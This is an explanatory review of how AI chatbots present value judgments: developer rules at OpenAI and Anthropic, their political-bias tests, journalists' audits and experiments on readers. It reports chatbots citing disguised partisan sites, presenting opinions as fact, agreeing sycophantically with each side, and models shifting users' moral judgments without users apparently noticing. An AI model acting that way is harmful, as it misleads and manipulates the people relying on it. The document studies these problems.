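NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot could fail by repeating a false story as true or by not challenging a false premise in the question. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The comparison is rough because these standards differ, and both concern false factual claims rather than opinions.

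The audits closest to the problem of lost attribution looked at websites that hide whose interests they serve. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that ChatGPT cited sites that were "thinly veiled political ads" in the style of local news. Asked which candidates for a Michigan seat in the US House cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan". It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited sites from this network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test.

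The Washington Post found a similar pattern with the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that Copilot cited the site in 75% of its answers about the election and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. These figures don't measure how often the assistants repeated the site's opinions as fact.

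Better attribution would only partly solve this problem. If Copilot had written "Vondra says", its readers would have known that a politician was praising NATO. But "According to the Kalamazoo Beacon" would probably have made ChatGPT's answer more convincing, because the name sounds like a local newspaper. Readers would need to know who was behind the site, which NPR could not find out.

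## What do developers require on contested values, and do models comply?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to keep their own opinions out of disputed moral and political questions, and in the companies' own tests, recent models mostly comply. These tests measure whether a model gives opinions and treats both sides alike, but reveal much less about whether readers can recognise the opinions that remain.

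### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules below come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates, including one in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither update's summary mentions a change to the rules on moral questions.

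By default, the right kind of answer depends on the question:

| Question | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| "Is the Earth flat?" | An answer based on reliable evidence |
| "Should slavery be legal?" | A clear statement that slavery is wrong |
| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Laws, social norms and cultural views, generally without taking a stance |
| "I like anchovy ice cream, what do you think about that?" | Casual conversation that respects the user's taste |

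OpenAI allows some value judgments. It requires the model to make one about slavery, and doesn't ask the model to label it as an opinion. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is "Yes, of course they should!", where "of course" strengthens the value judgment.

On disputed subjects, the approved answers rely on attribution. In an example about raising taxes on the wealthy, the model states in its own voice that higher taxes can bring in significant revenue, but attributes the view that they are fairer to "some proponents". This separates a factual claim from a value judgment. However, the same answer attributes to opponents the claim that higher taxes could discourage investment, which is a factual question economists can study. Readers can therefore tell from the attributions which claims people dispute, but not which of those claims evidence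 could settle.

The closest thing to a rule about marking opinions is that, on sensitive or controversial topics, the model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source. Two of OpenAI's examples of bad answers show that weaker wording isn't enough. One describes jirgas, the councils of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and adds that "they should likely be supplanted by modern courts", which is still the model's judgment despite the "likely". The other says that adopting a dog from a shelter "is often considered the better choice". OpenAI objects to its moralistic tone, but the phrase also leaves out who considers adoption better, as Copilot's "is considered an effective defense" did in its answer about NATO.

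These rules are defaults that users and developers can override, but only with explicit instructions, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). For example, a developer building a product on the model can tell it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the approved answer starts with "No" and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Such a user will recognise the answer as an opinion but cannot tell that the developer chose it. OpenAI promises not to let outside companies bias ChatGPT itself in this way.

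The Model Spec also covers some personal advice. When a user asks "Should I break up with him?", the approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", and "Honestly? Yes." counts as a violation. OpenAI therefore wants some of the indirectness that Cheng and colleagues measured in replies to requests for advice. OpenAI added this section in October 2025, after Cheng and colleagues had collected those replies, so the written rule can't explain their results. But OpenAI may have trained its models to behave this way before publishing the rule.

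### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic sets out its main rules in *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, and treats the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write some of the training data.

Under the constitution, Claude should hold back its opinion mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly. If someone asks for its view on a hot-button issue, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one, which warns the reader that the view might be influencing the rest of the answer. OpenAI's approved answer about affirmative action, when no developer has changed the default, can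 instead begin "I don't have any opinions on that", without that warning.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives more specific aims. Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, choose neutral terms over politically loaded ones, and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. The aim about loaded terms is the most relevant to marking opinion, because a loaded term can add an unmarked judgment to a factual claim. Claude should also try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This implies that it can condemn slavery without presenting other perspectives, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

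All these aims apply to Anthropic's own platforms. Companies that use Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own values.

Anthropic also trains Claude by rewarding answers that fit a list of character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A model could achieve this by leaving its judgments out, or by making as many conservative judgments as liberal ones without marking them as opinion.

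Both companies want models to handle disputed facts and disputed values in roughly the same way, by presenting the main views. Readers then learn that people disagree, but may not learn whether better evidence would end the disagreement. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post about the 2024 version, suggested that models should explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments. OpenAI's tax example partly does this in its last sentence, which says the decision involves both economic effects and "societal values regarding fairness". But the rules on objectivity don't require such a sentence.

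### The US government's rules

The US government has also set rules for the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that limits federal agencies to models that follow two "unbiased AI principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
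- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should apply the principles in their contracts. The order covers only government purchases, but Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* predicts that the changes will also reach widely released products. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

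The two principles separate factual uncertainty from ideological judgment more clearly than either company's rules do. The second principle makes an exception for ideological judgments that the developer discloses. Developers can disclose them without labeling the answers, by publishing documents such as the system prompt, which few people who ask a chatbot about taxes will look up.

The order also shows how hard it is to write about neutrality in neutral terms. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", a description many supporters of such programmes would reject.

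### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) tests whether ChatGPT follows the rule on objectivity, using about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question mentions "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

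GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the replies for five kinds of bias and gave each an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30% lower than the older GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. The grading was strict, and even the answers OpenAI had prepared as examples of objectivity didn't score zero.

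The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. When they showed bias, they most often presented political opinions as their own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's slant.

The score for "personal political expression" is the most relevant to opinion marking. It penalises a model for presenting a political opinion as its own instead of as somebody else's view. Here are three ways to word the same opinion:

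1. "The border should be more open."
2. "In my view, the border should be more open."
3. "Immigrant-rights groups argue that the border should be more open."

OpenAI's definition counts the version with "in my view" as biased, but not the attributed version. The flat statement should also count as biased, so labelling an opinion as its own doesn't make a model's answer any less biased under this definition. GPT-5's better score could mean that it gives fewer opinions or that it attributes more of them, and OpenAI doesn't report these separately.

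OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, as OpenAI points out, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were about politics, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test also excluded answers that used web search, so it wouldn't detect the kind of lost attribution that journalists found in news answers.

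*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias", which is slightly unfair because OpenAI uses the five kinds of bias as a working definition. But the article is right that the list is mostly about how the model behaves, such as whether it expresses opinions or echoes the user's anger. None of the five scores measures whether the answer is accurate.

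### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. The two requests in each pair take opposing points of view on the same topic. Requests may ask for a persuasive essay, an argument, a funny story, an assessment of the evidence or the model's own opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures.

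The main measure, even-handedness, is the share of request pairs in which both answers were similarly helpful and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

The comparison may favour Claude over GPT-5. Anthropic ran Claude with the system prompt from its website, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It included system prompts where they were publicly available, and acknowledges that they can noticeably affect the results. Gemini did well without one, so a system prompt isn't essential, but one might still have helped GPT-5.

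A high score for even-handedness doesn't show that a model marks its opinions. A persuasive essay in favour of a policy should contain plenty of unhedged judgments, which the user can recognise as advocacy because they asked for it. A model can pass an even-handedness test by writing one such essay for each side. That test is reasonable for essays, but less so when users want the model's own opinion. A model that agreed with both a supporter and an opponent of gun control, at equal length and with equally good arguments, might look even-handed, but Cheng and colleagues counted a similar habit in personal conflicts as sycophancy.

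The second measure is whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, such as with a counterargument or an "although" clause. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later. Such caveats can warn readers that people dispute a claim, but Anthropic also counts expressions of uncertainty, so a caveat about a statistic could count as much as one about a moral view.

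The third measure is refusals, which were rare. Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

The eight scores from the two companies therefore differ a lot in how much they reveal about marking:

| Score | Company | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | OpenAI | Opinions in the model's own voice, so partly marking |
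| User escalation | OpenAI | Charged language that amplifies the user's slant |
| User invalidation | OpenAI | Dismissive language about the user's view |
| Asymmetric coverage | OpenAI | Balance |
| Political refusals | OpenAI | Refusal |
| Even-handedness | Anthropic | Balance |
| Opposing perspectives | Anthropic | Balance and hedging, so partly whether a claim looks disputed |
| Refusals | Anthropic | Refusal |

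In 2026, Anthropic still described equal treatment as its goal. Before the US midterm elections, it said in an update that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, so that people can reach their own conclusions.

### Grading their own models

One objection to these tests is that each company wrote the rules, designed the test and used its own model as the grader. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* reports that researchers want independent replication of OpenAI's results. A grader may share the blind spots of the models it grades, particularly if the same company trained them on similar ideas of neutral writing.

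Anthropic has published the most to answer this objection. It released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test, and it used GPT-5 as a second grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% agreement among people who did a similar task.

Because most pairs were even-handed, much of the graders' agreement could be due to chance. If each grader passed 90% of the pairs, about the average across the six models, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.56. The graders' overall scores for the models also correlated well (0.86 for even-handedness), but with only six models, one unusual result can strongly affect the correlation.

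Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, while Claude failed it because that answer didn't do what the user had asked. The graders also differed on pairs where both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. They therefore disagreed partly about what counts as fair, and adding a third model wouldn't resolve that.

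OpenAI checked the grader for its bias test against example answers it had prepared, but published only a simplified version of the grading instructions. It has been more open about a broader test. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released 596 prompts that cover all the text-related parts of the Model Spec, each with a short note on what an acceptable answer must do. Researchers reviewed every prompt and note by hand and checked the notes against human-labelled sample answers.

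GPT-5 Thinking then graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. An answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7:

| Model | Answers that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models don't consistently beat GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. This could be due to the grader's bias towards its own answers, chance, or a real difference between the models. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how common or important each situation is. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o comes from judging an older model by newer rules.

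The test is too broad to measure how well models follow the rules on opinion. It covers 225 specific requirements with fewer than three prompts each on average. The score for the part of the Model Spec that includes objectivity also covers rules against lying and flattery. In a sample run of the public code, *Model Spec Evals*, GPT-4o-mini passed 67% of the prompts for that part, but it might have failed the rest by voicing opinions or by flattering users.

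OpenAI doesn't expect its models to follow the Model Spec perfectly, because it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what they do, and training can accidentally teach them something else. OpenAI has also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about the rules themselves, though such a survey can't show whether the models follow them. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and that OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't.

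### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers can test models against a developer's rules without the developer's help. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In its main analysis, a developer's own model also judges the answers. This serves as a minimum standard, despite critics' complaints about self-grading, because a company can't easily blame a hostile or confused grader when its own judge finds that its model broke its rules. A pass is much weaker evidence, since the model and the judge may misinterpret a rule in the same way, so *SpecEval* also tries judges and rules from other developers.

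Other outside research has focused on political leaning. Older studies often gave models political quizzes, and the models generally scored as left-wing and libertarian. But quizzes, like prompts that require a verdict, can produce opinions that a model wouldn't otherwise give. OpenAI used open-ended questions in its test partly because multiple-choice questions cover so little of everyday use. Quizzes may still reveal a leaning that affects which facts a model mentions, but they can't show how the model words an opinion.

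Asking readers measures the effect of wording more directly. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. These findings are compatible with the high scores for even-handedness, because a model can help both sides equally when they ask for essays and still seem slanted when it answers a question in its own words. Readers may notice a slant precisely when a model states its opinion openly, so perceived slant isn't the same as unmarked opinion.

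Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes that people on each side of an issue should decide what is neutral. Researchers would ask them whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. One way to put this as a formula is:

> score of an answer = approval on the side that approves of it least

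Suppose 85% of people who want higher taxes on the wealthy consider an answer fair, but only 45% of those who oppose them do. The answer scores 45%, the lower of the two figures. Another answer, which 65% of supporters and 60% of opponents consider fair, scores 60% and is the better choice, even though its average approval is slightly lower.

This method removes the developer's model from the grading, and each side can object to loaded words that a neutral grader might miss. But an answer that stated both sides' values as facts could still get high approval. Researchers could check for this by also asking the same people which sentences they took to be opinions.

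## Do readers notice the difference, and does the wording change what they think?

Many readers don't recognise an unmarked opinion as an opinion, and small changes in wording can affect what people believe and do. But most experiments on the wording of AI answers used factual questions, and experiments on moral advice mostly varied the model's recommendation rather than how it marked its opinions.

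### How well people sort statements unaided

In a 2018 survey, Pew Research Center showed people five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline cases. Respondents had to classify each one as factual, "whether you think it is accurate or not", or as an opinion, whether or not they agreed with it. They classified 69% of the ten clear statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mettler and Mondak (2024) gave the same ten statements and two new ones to 2,500 Americans in March 2019 and reported the results in *Fact-opinion differentiation*. Respondents classified 65% of the original ten correctly.

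| Share who sorted the statement correctly | Kind | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abortion should be legal in most cases" | Opinion | 80% | 73% |
| "Democracy is the greatest form of government" | Opinion | 69% | 58% |
| "Diversity helps make America great" | Opinion | – | 48% |
| "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" | Factual | 77% | 70% |
| "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" | Factual | – | 26% |

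The surveys presented the opinions without "I think" or the name of anyone who held them, so the results give a rough idea of how readers handle unmarked opinions. On average, 28% of people failed to recognise each of Pew's five opinions as an opinion in 2018, and 36% failed in 2019. People did best on the abortion statement, the only opinion that used "should". The word may have helped, but most people also know that abortion is controversial.

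Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people called the false statement about the Earth's age an opinion because they thought its believers were wrong but entitled to their opinion. Pew also found that people who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it. Many people therefore seem to use "opinion" for a claim they doubt.

Party loyalty also affects the answers. In Pew's survey, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans classified the statement about Obama's birthplace as factual. For the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy, 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans did so. Mettler and Mondak measured this tendency across all 12 statements, alongside a score for accuracy:

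> accuracy = (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ 12, or 0 if the result is negative

Someone with nine right answers scores 0.5. The partisan error score works the same way, but counts answers that treat the person's own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. Accuracy averaged 27% and partisan error averaged 28.5%.

Mettler and Mondak also report that 46% of people got six or fewer answers right, which is no better than chance. If everyone had guessed every answer, about 61% would have scored that low. Guessers would also average about 11% on both measures, so luck explains some of the partisan error, but not most of it. Better-educated and better-informed people made fewer random mistakes but about as many partisan ones. This suggests that the readers most likely to mistake a model's political opinion for a fact are those who already agree with it.

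The problem also exists outside the United States. In *That's just, like, your opinion*, Goldberg and Marquart (2024) asked people in ten European countries to sort six statements about the European Union into facts and opinions. Respondents had considerable difficulty with both.

Naming a source may not help readers much. In a separate part of its survey, Pew attributed some statements to Fox News, The New York Times or USA Today, and the attribution didn't change how Republicans or Democrats classified the opinions. This is a weak test of attribution, though, because an outlet's name doesn't show whether a statement comes from its reporting or its opinion section.

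### "You should" and "most people think you should"

Kuang and Bicchieri (2024), in *Language matters*, tested whether attributing a normative statement changes what people do. They gave 1,450 people ten tokens each to keep or donate to charity. Most participants first saw a message about donating all ten, which the researchers had written without a language model:

| Message | Donated all ten tokens |
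|---|---|
| "Donate all 10 tokens to the charity" | 35% |
| "People should donate all 10 tokens to the charity" | 29% |
| "Most people think one should donate all 10 tokens to the charity" | 12% |
| No message | about 5% |

(The last figure is calculated from the paper's odds ratios.) Hart and colleagues cite this experiment as a comparison between telling people what they should do and "descriptive" wording. The weaker message was about what other people think is right, although "descriptive" could suggest it was about how much other people donate.

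The participants' comments help explain the difference. About 20% of those who saw a "most people think" message found it vague, compared with 7% of those who saw a direct one. They asked who these people were and how many there were. A more precise attribution, such as "seven in ten Americans", might have worked better.

The direct messages may have worked partly because people took them for instructions. Of those who saw the bare command, 61% described it as a rule or part of the task. The message with "should" also annoyed some people, and 31% of those who saw it said they felt coerced. It raised the average donation from 2.9 tokens to 4.2, which was not significantly higher than the average with "most people think one should".

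In another experiment, 1,453 people decided how much of 30 tokens to return to a partner who had trusted them with money. Whether messages were direct or attributed made no significant difference. Kuang and Bicchieri think this is because most people already feel strongly that they should repay trust. If this also applies to advice from models, dropping an attribution would matter most when readers don't already have a firm view. Hart and colleagues suggest that models' wording could change what people feel obliged to do, but they did not test this.

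### Hedged answers to factual questions

Experiments on hedging in AI answers mostly use factual questions, because researchers can then check whether a hedge helped people avoid mistakes. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Half the answers were wrong. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, which the researchers chose at random:

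| | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly | Willing to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. However, the evidence that "I" makes a hedge work better is weak. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system. Within the impersonal group, agreement fell from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones. The drop in the first-person group was smaller, from 80% to 73%, and not significant.

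"I'm not sure" also both mentions the speaker and expresses doubt, which matter separately for opinions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) helps separate them by reporting how often people relied on factual answers after various first-person phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Still, the range is so wide that the stated confidence clearly mattered, and mentioning the speaker did not by itself stop people from relying on the answers.

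First-person wording may make a claim more persuasive. Kim and colleagues describe marketing research by Oba and Berger in which first-person hedges such as "I feel like" persuaded people more than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". If the same is true of models, "in my view" could make an opinion easier to recognise and easier to accept.

More detailed signs of doubt don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people factual medical answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Some versions showed the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and marking uncertain steps made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays also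 looked quite different, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

A conversational tone can also affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, Penn State, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which an AI health assistant gave 477 people false information, including a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. A small warning icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, but some participants could choose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more suspicious.

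These were factual claims too, but the result is relevant to personal advice, where models often sound warm. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, also warns that a cooperative tone may make readers less vigilant.

### Does moral advice from models change people's minds?

Experiments on moral advice, which is normative, generally find that models can influence people's judgments. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it. Participants read one of its answers and then gave their own view. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and the adviser, so the results apply to attentive readers, and excluding so many people could have distorted the comparison.

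A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), tested whether the arguments were what persuaded people. Participants saw a recommendation with or without reasons, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". ChatGPT's advice influenced judgments even without reasons, and the paper concludes that people follow it because they want help with a hard dilemma. If so, readers may accept a flat "you should" without noticing that it lacks support.

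Longer conversations can have effects that last for weeks. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome. In one experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the versions, and their judgments moved towards its principles. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations in how much weight they gave to moral rules and by 1.0 in how much they gave to outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.5 and 0.7.

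In a second experiment with 274 people, Lyu and colleagues estimated that the stronger attachment to rules also made people less willing to vote for 11 proposed policies the model had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The version that argued from outcomes had no such effect. The estimate assumes that no other difference between people explains why those who favour moral rules also oppose the policies.

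Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found lasting changes in people's moral values after five-minute chats with Doubao 1.5 Pro, a Chinese model. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone rated an act above 5 on a nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

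The high ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their comparison chats were about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs, so the experiment doesn't show how much discussing the acts with a chatbot that took no side would have changed people's minds.

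### Do people notice, and whose advice do they prefer?

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but they inferred this from ratings instead of asking. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Someone could give both chatbots the same ratings and still know that one had been trying to persuade them.

People also rate models' moral advice highly. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The 187 participants, who included laypeople, business students, scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice when they had to choose.

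*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, found more resistance. Participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people who say this can still be influenced by the robot's advice, and the robot may not have used a language model.

There is little evidence on any of these questions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how moral advisers influence people. It also suggests that AI's subtle influence may be mostly limited to moral questions. If so, the hedging experiments are a poor guide to moral advice. Where a model is specified, the moral experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Doubao 1.5 Pro, which are all older systems.

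### Would marking the opinion help?

None of these experiments compared the same opinion from a model with and without a label such as "in my view". Any conclusion about whether unlabeled opinions mislead people more is therefore an inference from related evidence, and it depends on what "mislead" means.

Readers are probably more likely to mistake an opinion for a fact when it isn't marked as an opinion. More than a quarter of survey respondents failed to recognise a typical unmarked opinion, even though they had been asked to look for opinions. People reading a chatbot's reply haven't been asked to do this, so they may miss more.

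The evidence is mixed on whether the wording changes readers' own judgments. "Most people think one should" led fewer people to donate everything than "people should" did. But that wording attributes the view to other people, so the result may not apply to "in my view", which attributes it to the model. Readers who knew that moral advice came from ChatGPT still followed it. A label could therefore help people see that a sentence is an opinion without making them any less likely to adopt that opinion.

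An experiment could test both effects by giving people the same moral advice in four versions: with no qualifier, with "in my view", with "I'm not sure, but", and with a survey figure showing how many people agree. Participants would give their own judgment before and after reading, say whether the advice was a factual claim or an opinion, and estimate how many people disagree with it. Comparing "in my view" with "I'm not sure, but" would show whether readers respond to the opinion label or only to expressed doubt.

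## When is an unmarked value judgment a fault?

People make unmarked value judgments all the time, and usually nobody minds. "That was kind of her" doesn't need "in my view". An unmarked judgment from a model is a fault only if readers lose something by it, and developers could choose among four policies. A model could mark every value judgment as opinion, mark only the disputed ones, give none and report who holds what, or speak flatly, as people usually do. Here is how each policy might word three judgments, the second of them for a user who has repeated a friend's secret:

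| Policy | Slavery | The secret | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every judgment | "In my view, slavery was wrong." | "I think you should apologise." | "In my view, abortion is wrong." |
| Mark only disputed judgments | "Slavery was wrong." | "You should apologise." | "In my view, abortion is wrong, but many people disagree." |
| Report who holds what | "Almost everyone today condemns slavery." | "Most people would expect an apology." | "The Catholic Church teaches that abortion is wrong. Many people disagree." |
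| Speak flatly | "Slavery was wrong." | "You should apologise." | "Abortion is wrong." |

OpenAI and Anthropic mix these policies, since they generally want their models to report views on abortion but let them condemn slavery outright.

### The case for each policy

If a model marks every judgment, nobody has to decide which ones are disputed, and readers can pick out all the judgments, including those they share and might otherwise take for facts. But readers then can't tell from the label which judgments are disputed, and "In my view, slavery was wrong" sounds as though the writer expects some decent people to disagree. Marking every judgment is also hard to do, because even phrases like "a clear summary" and "a generous offer" contain judgments, and a reply that labelled all of them would be unreadable.

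A model that only reports who holds which view is making factual claims that readers can check, and it doesn't push millions of users towards one side. This approach works for abortion, where churches, parties and pollsters have put many people's views on record. It works much less well for the question about the secret. The user wanted advice, and nobody has polled the public about this quarrel, so "most people would expect an apology" is a guess that looks like a survey result. Choosing whose views to report also takes judgment. An answer on abortion could quote bishops, doctors or women who have had abortions, and the choice affects what readers conclude.

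The best argument for leaving value judgments unmarked is that words like "wrong" and "should" already show that a sentence is a judgment. Friends talk this way without misleading each other, but they know each other well enough to allow for a recent divorce or a habit of siding with the underdog. Users know much less about where a model's views come from. They may also read "abortion is wrong" in the same tone the model just used to give the boiling point of water.

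Marking only disputed judgments seems the best of the four options. The model can state plainly that slavery was wrong, and when readers do see a label, they can tell that informed people reject the judgment. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as disputed.

### What a realist, an expressivist and a relativist would write

To a moral realist, slavery was wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, so calling this "just my opinion" understates a moral truth, much as "in my opinion, the Earth is round" would understate a physical one. Realists don't have to make flat statements about abortion, though, because they think someone in that dispute is mistaken but may not know who. A realist who is unsure has reason to write "abortion may be wrong" rather than "in my view, abortion is wrong", because only the first admits doubt.

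Expressivists have a different reason to accept unmarked value judgments. They see simple moral statements as the conventional way to express attitudes for or against something, as van Roojen (2015) explains in *Expressivism*. On this view, "Slavery was wrong" is the normal way to voice disapproval, and it adds no factual claim that an opinion label could withdraw. A. J. Ayer, who held an early version of the view, compared "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" to saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror. "I disapprove of abortion" would not be a more careful way to say that abortion is wrong, because, like "tasty to me", it is a factual claim about the speaker.

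Expressivism raises a problem for language models because a sentence that expresses disapproval normally comes from someone who disapproves. If nothing in a model amounts to disapproval, its statement that "slavery was wrong" resembles a recorded message thanking callers for their patience. This is less of a problem for moral realists, who think the statement can be true regardless of what produced it.

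For a relativist, an unmarked value judgment leaves out a standard that the writer could name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relativism about truth from contextualism. On relativism about truth, the sentence keeps its meaning and only its truth depends on the standard. On contextualism, "wrong" changes its meaning with the context, somewhat as "here" does. A contextualist therefore has more reason to name the standard, since readers who don't know it may not know what the writer is claiming.

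Naming the standard behind a value judgment can backfire. "By today's standards, slavery was wrong" sounds like an excuse for slave owners. Some relativists would go further and judge people by the standards of the society they lived in. Slavery would then be just by the norms of a slave society, which many critics consider the most serious objection to relativism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

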